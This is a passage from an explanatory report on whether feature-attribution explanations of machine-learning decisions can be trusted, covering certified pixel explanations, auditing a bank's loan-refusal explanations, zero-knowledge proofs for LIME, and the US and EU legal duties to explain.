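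Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, certify individual pixels. Randomised smoothing replaces a single answer with a majority vote over noisy copies of the input. For a pixel, the question is whether it belongs to the top K per cent of the ranking:

1. Make 100 copies of the image and add random noise with a standard deviation of σ to each.
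2. Compute an attribution for every copy and mark the top K per cent of pixels.
3. Count how often each pixel is in the marked group.
4. Certify the pixel as important if a statistical test shows that it would be in the group for more than a share τ of all possible noisy copies. Certify it as unimportant if it would be outside the group that often, and otherwise leave it undecided.

The possible copies form a cloud around the image. An edit of size d moves the cloud's centre by d, but the old and new clouds overlap, so the vote can't change abruptly. In the worst case, a flat boundary at right angles to the edit separates the copies that vote "important" from the rest. Any other boundary with the same initial vote loses votes no faster. If Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, a vote of p falls at worst to

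Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ).

This stays above one half as long as d is smaller than σΦ⁻¹(p). Since a certified pixel has a vote of more than τ, its guaranteed radius is

R = σΦ⁻¹(τ).

The main experiments used σ = 0.15 and τ = 0.75. Three quarters of a standard bell curve lies below 0.674, so R = 0.15 × 0.674 ≈ 0.10. After an edit of size 0.05, a vote of 75 per cent would still be at least 63 per cent. After an edit of size 0.10, it could fall to 50 per cent, where the guarantee ends.

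The software estimates each vote from 100 copies, so the certificate holds with 99.9 per cent probability rather than with certainty. For a single pixel, at least 89 of the 100 copies have to agree before the test can conclude that the true share is above 75 per cent. When Anani and colleagues raised τ to 0.95, no method had any certified pixels. Even complete agreement wouldn't have been enough, because a pixel with a true share of 95 per cent has a 0.6 per cent chance of getting all 100 votes, which is more than the 0.1 per cent chance of error the certificate allows.

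### How many pixels get a certificate?

Anani and colleagues applied the procedure to 12 attribution methods and five ImageNet classifiers, using 100 photographs. When the methods scored the input pixels, RISE had the largest share of certified pixels, followed by layer-wise relevance propagation. The share was close to zero for the plain gradient, guided backpropagation, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients. Most methods did better when they scored the cells of the network's last layer, as Grad-CAM normally does, but this makes the maps coarser.

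The guarantee covers only very small edits. If colour values run from 0 to 1 in 255 steps, a radius of 0.10 covers a change of one step to about 650 of a photograph's 150,528 values. The barely visible change of 0.01 to every value, described earlier, moves the image 39 times as far as that radius. More noise gives a larger radius, but with most methods it also leaves more pixels undecided.

The cost depends on the attribution method. RISE used 6,000 masks for each map, so certifying one photograph took 600,000 runs of the classifier.

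The share of certified pixels can also be misleading when K is small, because it includes pixels certified as unimportant. If a method assigned scores at random, then with K = 10 each pixel would be outside the top group in 90 per cent of copies. This is above the 75 per cent threshold, so with enough copies every pixel would be certified as unimportant. With K = 50, none would be certified. The share certified as important is therefore more useful.

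A certificate covers only the vote over noisy copies of one image, not the original map. Noppel shows that, for geometric reasons, a guarantee around one input can't always be extended to all inputs, even with more computing power. A certificate also doesn't protect against a developer who has altered the model or reported scores from a different one. Cryptographic proofs address those cases.

### A stable attribution can still be wrong

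A program that ranks the pixels of every photograph in the same order, from the centre to the corners, is perfectly stable. Every pixel would get a certificate at any radius, although the ranking contains no information about the model.

Anani and colleagues found something close to this at the last layer of ResNet-18, where the plain gradient and guided backpropagation had the highest shares of certified pixels because they produced nearly the same grid pattern for every image. To test whether the certified pixels were in the right place, they joined four photographs of different classes into one picture and computed attributions for the class of one of them. The certified pixels from these two methods fell in the correct photograph no more often than chance would predict.

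Removing the same pixels nevertheless lowered the classifier's confidence sharply. Anani and colleagues suspect that the grid of holes disrupted the network, so this removal test would have wrongly supported a stable but uninformative map. The results for RISE and layer-wise relevance propagation show that a map can be both stable and accurate. Their certified pixels were almost all in the correct photograph when K was 10, and removing them lowered confidence more steeply than for any other method that scored input pixels.

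Training for stability carries the same risk. Noppel points out that a penalty on the difference between the heatmaps of an original and an edited picture is zero if the network produces the same heatmap for every picture. His versions therefore also compare the heatmaps with those of the undefended network, which prevents a constant heatmap but preserves any faults in the undefended network's heatmaps.

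The correct attribution sometimes changes, as it did for the applicant whose debts passed £10,000. A defence that kept the scores fixed would have hidden the additional reason for the refusal.

A removal test could complement a stability test, because a heatmap manipulated to show a square should rank the pixels badly. Noppel suggests using removal tests to detect manipulated explanations. But researchers designed these tests to compare methods by averaging over many inputs. It is still unknown whether the tests can identify a single false heatmap, or whether an attacker could produce one that passes.

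## How can someone who cannot see the model check an explanation?

A refused loan applicant can't use most of these defences, because they require access to the model, which the bank keeps secret. The applicant gets a decision and a short list of reasons, such as low income and high debts. The bank produces both, and it benefits from a list that the applicant can't use to challenge the refusal.

### Explanations between opposed parties

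Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, argue that explanations computed after a decision fail when the parties' interests conflict. The applicant wants to contest the refusal or do better next time, and a false explanation helps with neither. But the bank has little reason to give a true one. It may deal with an applicant only once, so it risks less by misleading them than an adviser who needs people's trust over time.

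The bank may not need to lie. Bordt and colleagues argue that a complicated model has no single true reason for a decision, so the bank can pick a convenient explanation from several defensible ones. It can choose the attribution method, the settings, the background data and the model itself. On a dataset of diabetes patients, a linear model and a random forest agreed on 94 per cent of test cases, but their SHAP scores could differ even when they made the same prediction for a patient. If a bank chose between two such models, an examiner could hardly object to its choice.

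An examiner needs to submit inputs and read the decisions to check whether explanations match the model. With the same access, the examiner can test the decisions directly, for instance by comparing refusal rates for men and women. Bordt and colleagues conclude that the bank's explanations are useless once an examiner has this access.

One reply is that a regulator could fix the method, settings and background data for every lender, so that all their scores measure the same thing. The bank would still have some freedom because it would choose the model. In *ExpProof*, Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025) accept much of the criticism but propose a technical remedy that requires the bank to prove it followed the agreed method.

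Another reply is that applicants can't learn from refusal rates what counted against them, and yes/no decisions can hide unequal treatment. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* gives the example of two loan applicants who differ only in a protected characteristic, such as ethnic origin. Both get the loan, but the model counts debt more heavily against one and income more heavily in favour of the other. Truthful scores would show this difference, which can't be seen in refusal rates.

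An examiner who can query the model could compute such scores without the bank's help. The argument is therefore strong against explanations the bank supplies, but much weaker against attribution the examiner runs. Bordt and colleagues partly concede this by accepting that an examiner's own tests may resemble explanation algorithms.

### Why one explanation cannot expose a lie

*The Bouncer Problem* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) compares the bank to a bouncer who turns people away because of their skin colour but blames their shoes. The bank does the same when it explains a refusal using the harmless-looking stand-in model described earlier. A stand-in is easy to find because it has to match the real model on only one applicant. Exactly half of all possible yes/no models that use only permitted features would refuse that applicant, because each model that refuses can be paired with one that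 gives the opposite answers.

Comparing two cases can expose a false explanation. If a bouncer turns someone away because of their shoes but admits someone else with the same shoes, the shoes weren't the real reason. Le Merrer and Trédan call two applicants an incoherent pair if they have the same permitted features but get different decisions. Every model that uses a forbidden feature has at least one such pair, though finding it could mean trying every possible input.

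They used 30 small neural networks, trained on a German dataset of 1,000 bank customers, to measure how common these pairs are. They took 50 customers, replaced each one's sensitive features with those of the other 49 in turn, and counted how often the decision changed. The last column, calculated from these rates, is the number of pairs needed for a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one change.

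| Features swapped | Decisions changed (per cent) | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|
| Sex and marital status | 0.27 | 1,704 |
| Age | 1.40 | 327 |
| Employment | 1.86 | 246 |
| Foreign worker | 2.27 | 201 |
| All four | 4.25 | 107 |

Le Merrer and Trédan give higher numbers, from 160 to 2,555 pairs, but these are for a 99.9 per cent chance. Either way, a regulator could submit a few hundred invented applications, but an applicant could not. Real applicants who match on every permitted feature are rare, and the bank can limit queries or block anyone who sends too many. The rates also varied widely between the networks, so testing a particular bank's model could take many more pairs.

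### What applicants can learn by pooling their cases

Applicants could instead pool the decisions and explanations they receive. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, calculate how many cases this would take. They treat an explanation as a simple rule g that applies within a region R around one applicant. For example, the bank might say that it refuses applicants of a similar age and income if their debts exceed £10,000. If f is the bank's model, the rule's error is

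Pr[ g(x′) ≠ f(x′), given that x′ is in R ],

which is the share of similar applicants for whom the rule gives the wrong decision. The auditor wants to know how many of the bank's explanations have an error above a chosen limit γ.

The answer depends on λ, the smallest share of the population that any explanation's region covers. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that the number of cases needed grows roughly as 1/λ. Whatever auditing method the applicants use, there is a model with explanations for which a smaller number leaves at least a one-in-three chance of a wrong estimate. They also describe a method that succeeds with about

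1/ε₂² + 1/(λγ²ε₁²)

cases, leaving out constants and logarithms. Here ε₁ is the tolerated relative error in the limit γ, and ε₂ is the tolerated error in the share of bad explanations. If each region covers one applicant in 1,000 and both γ and ε₁ are 0.1, the second term is ten million. With only 1,000 pooled cases, each explanation would have about one other applicant to test it against.

The region an explanation covers can become extremely small as the number of features grows. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg construct a dataset with d features whose points lie on three nested spheres, with the middle sphere in one class and the other two in the other. For a point on the outer sphere, any linear explanation either is wrong on at least a sixth of its region or covers at most 3^(1−d) of the data. With 20 features, that coverage is less than one case in a billion.

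They designed this example to be difficult, and they accept that some explanations of small tables can be checked. SHAP falls outside their framework because its scores don't specify a region or a rule that other applicants' cases could contradict. The result also assumes that the auditor sees a random sample of cases. An auditor who can choose the inputs could concentrate them in one region, which is a good reason to give regulators more access than applicants.

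### Do people notice altered explanations?

In *Deceptive AI Explanations*, Schneider, Meske and Vlachos (2020) tested whether people can detect false explanations without any of this analysis. They altered a text classifier's Grad-CAM scores for words, either by setting the scores of chosen words, such as words about gender, to zero or by randomly changing the size of every score.

The altered explanations fooled people in an experiment with 200 participants. This is plausible because readers see only the altered version, and a list with one word missing still looks complete. The experiment concerned text, so it is only indirect evidence that altered explanations of loan decisions would fool people too.

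Trained software did better and, given enough knowledge of the subject, detected even seemingly minor alterations with more than 80 per cent accuracy. But training it required examples already labelled as truthful or altered, which a group of applicants is unlikely to have.

Schneider and colleagues also propose a check that doesn't need labelled examples. The auditor trains several substitute models on the provider's reported decisions and explains them with a trusted method. The provider's explanations are suspicious if they differ from the substitutes' explanations much more than the substitutes' explanations differ from one another. But models that make the same decisions can rank features very differently, as the example with two identical columns showed. The more the substitutes' explanations vary, the harder it is to detect a false explanation from the provider.

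### How a bank can prove its calculation without revealing the model

Consistency checks leave the work to the applicants. ExpProof transfers it to the bank, using a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that convinces someone a statement is true without revealing the secret data behind it. The procedure works as follows:

1. Before anyone applies, the bank publishes a commitment to its model. This is a short string computed from the model's weights that doesn't reveal them, but the bank can't later find different weights that match it. The bank also commits to a secret random number. The model's architecture is public, and the settings for LIME are either public or committed too.
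2. The applicant submits the application together with another random number.
3. The bank adds the two random numbers and uses the sum as a key to generate altered copies of the application. Neither side controls the sum, so the bank can't keep drawing new copies until it likes the scores.
4. The bank runs the model on the application and the copies, then fits LIME's linear model to the outputs. In the tests there were 300 copies, and the explanation listed the top five features.
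5. The bank produces a proof that it used the committed weights and the agreed key, that the outputs are correct, that the linear model is close to the best possible fit, and that the listed features have the largest coefficients.
6. The applicant's software checks the proof without seeing the weights.

The proof checks the bank's linear model instead of repeating the search for the best one, because checking is easier. The bank also supplies numbers that the software uses to calculate a lower limit on the quantity being minimised. If the value for the bank's linear model is within a small margin of that limit, no other linear model can be much better.

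Yadav and colleagues tested several versions of LIME on three tables about income and credit, with 14 to 23 features. For neural networks explained with standard LIME, generating a proof took at most about 1.5 minutes, checking it took at most 0.12 seconds, and the proof was no larger than 13 kilobytes. These are the results for one version of standard LIME and for BorderLIME, a slower variant that starts from a nearby point where the decision changes:

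| Explanation and model | Minutes to prove | Seconds to check | Kilobytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, neural network | 1.17 | 0.11 | 10.4 |
| LIME, random forest | 2.02 | 0.14 | 16.2 |
| BorderLIME, neural network | 4.85 | 0.30 | 18.3 |
| BorderLIME, random forest | 8.46 | 0.44 | 17.3 |

BorderLIME is useful for an applicant far from the decision boundary. Without it, the model may refuse every altered copy of the application, and a linear model can't learn anything from identical decisions.

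An applicant could check such a proof on an ordinary computer, but the computing resources the bank would need for a realistic model are unknown. The neural networks tested had two layers of 16 units, with fewer than 1,000 parameters, and the forests had five or six trees. Even so, the bank's side ran on a server with 64 processors and 256 gigabytes of memory.

### What the proof leaves open

ExpProof rules out stand-in models and invented scores. Because the prediction has to come from the committed weights, an employee also can't refuse someone out of personal dislike and then blame the model, a case Schneider and colleagues describe.

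A valid proof doesn't show that the committed model is fair. If a bank trains a discriminatory model to produce innocent-looking explanations and then commits to it, every proof will still be valid. Yadav and colleagues suggest adding a proof of how the bank trained the model. That could rule out a hidden training goal, but unfairness can also come from the training data.

The proof also doesn't show that LIME describes the model well, since even the best linear fit can be poor. The bank may also have committed to a neighbourhood width that gives a convenient ranking. The applicant has to know that the bank gave everyone the same commitment, so the bank should publish it in a public register or file it with a regulator.

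### What the law requires

In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender that refuses credit to give the applicant the specific, principal reasons or tell them how to request them. Saying that the applicant's credit score was too low is not enough. Under the official commentary, the reasons must accurately describe factors the lender considered. A list from a stand-in model would therefore break the rule, although the applicant may be unable to prove it.

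The commentary still lets the lender choose the baseline. For a system that awards points, the lender may lawfully compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for applicants who only just passed or for all applicants. Suppose an applicant has 20 points for income and 15 for payment history. Applicants who only just passed average 30 on both factors, while all applicants average 45 for income and 35 for payment history. Compared with those who only just passed, the applicant's main reason for denial is payment history, with a gap of 15 points against 10 for income. Compared with all applicants, it is income, with a gap of 25 points against 20 for payment history.

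Bordt and colleagues found no general duty to explain decisions in the draft of the European Union's AI Act that they examined in 2022, but Article 86 of the final Act includes one. It covers decisions based on most of the high-risk systems listed in the Act, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. A person can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The Article doesn't require feature scores or any particular method.

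Article 86 was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. The National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that amendments which took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems, to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring and to 2 August 2028 for the others. Because Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, it is unclear whether applicants can rely on it before December 2027.

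### What a provider should disclose

Neither law requires the bank to publish the choices behind its scores. Sarpong and Commey argue that an attribution has meaning only relative to such choices, and they propose a checklist for research papers. A similar list for a lender would include:

| Item | What to state | What an auditor with access can check |
|---|---|---|
| Method | name, software version, settings and, for SHAP, how it replaces absent features | whether the same method gives the same scores |
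| Baseline | the reference values and the model's output for them | whether the scores add up, if the method is complete |
| Background data | the number of records, their source and how the bank chose them | whether they resemble the stated comparison group |
| Random seed | the seed, the number of samples and who chose the seed | whether the order of the features changes with other seeds |
| Removal test | the replacement values, the control and the change in output | whether the ranking beats a matched control |

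Bordt and colleagues warn that documentation can create an appearance of objectivity without any real value. Disclosure therefore helps mainly if someone with access to the model can check it. The bank should also settle the first four items before applications arrive. Otherwise it could try many seeds and publish the one that puts a convenient feature first, or choose a different comparison group for each refusal. It should run the removal test on the applicant's own record instead of reporting an average over all customers.
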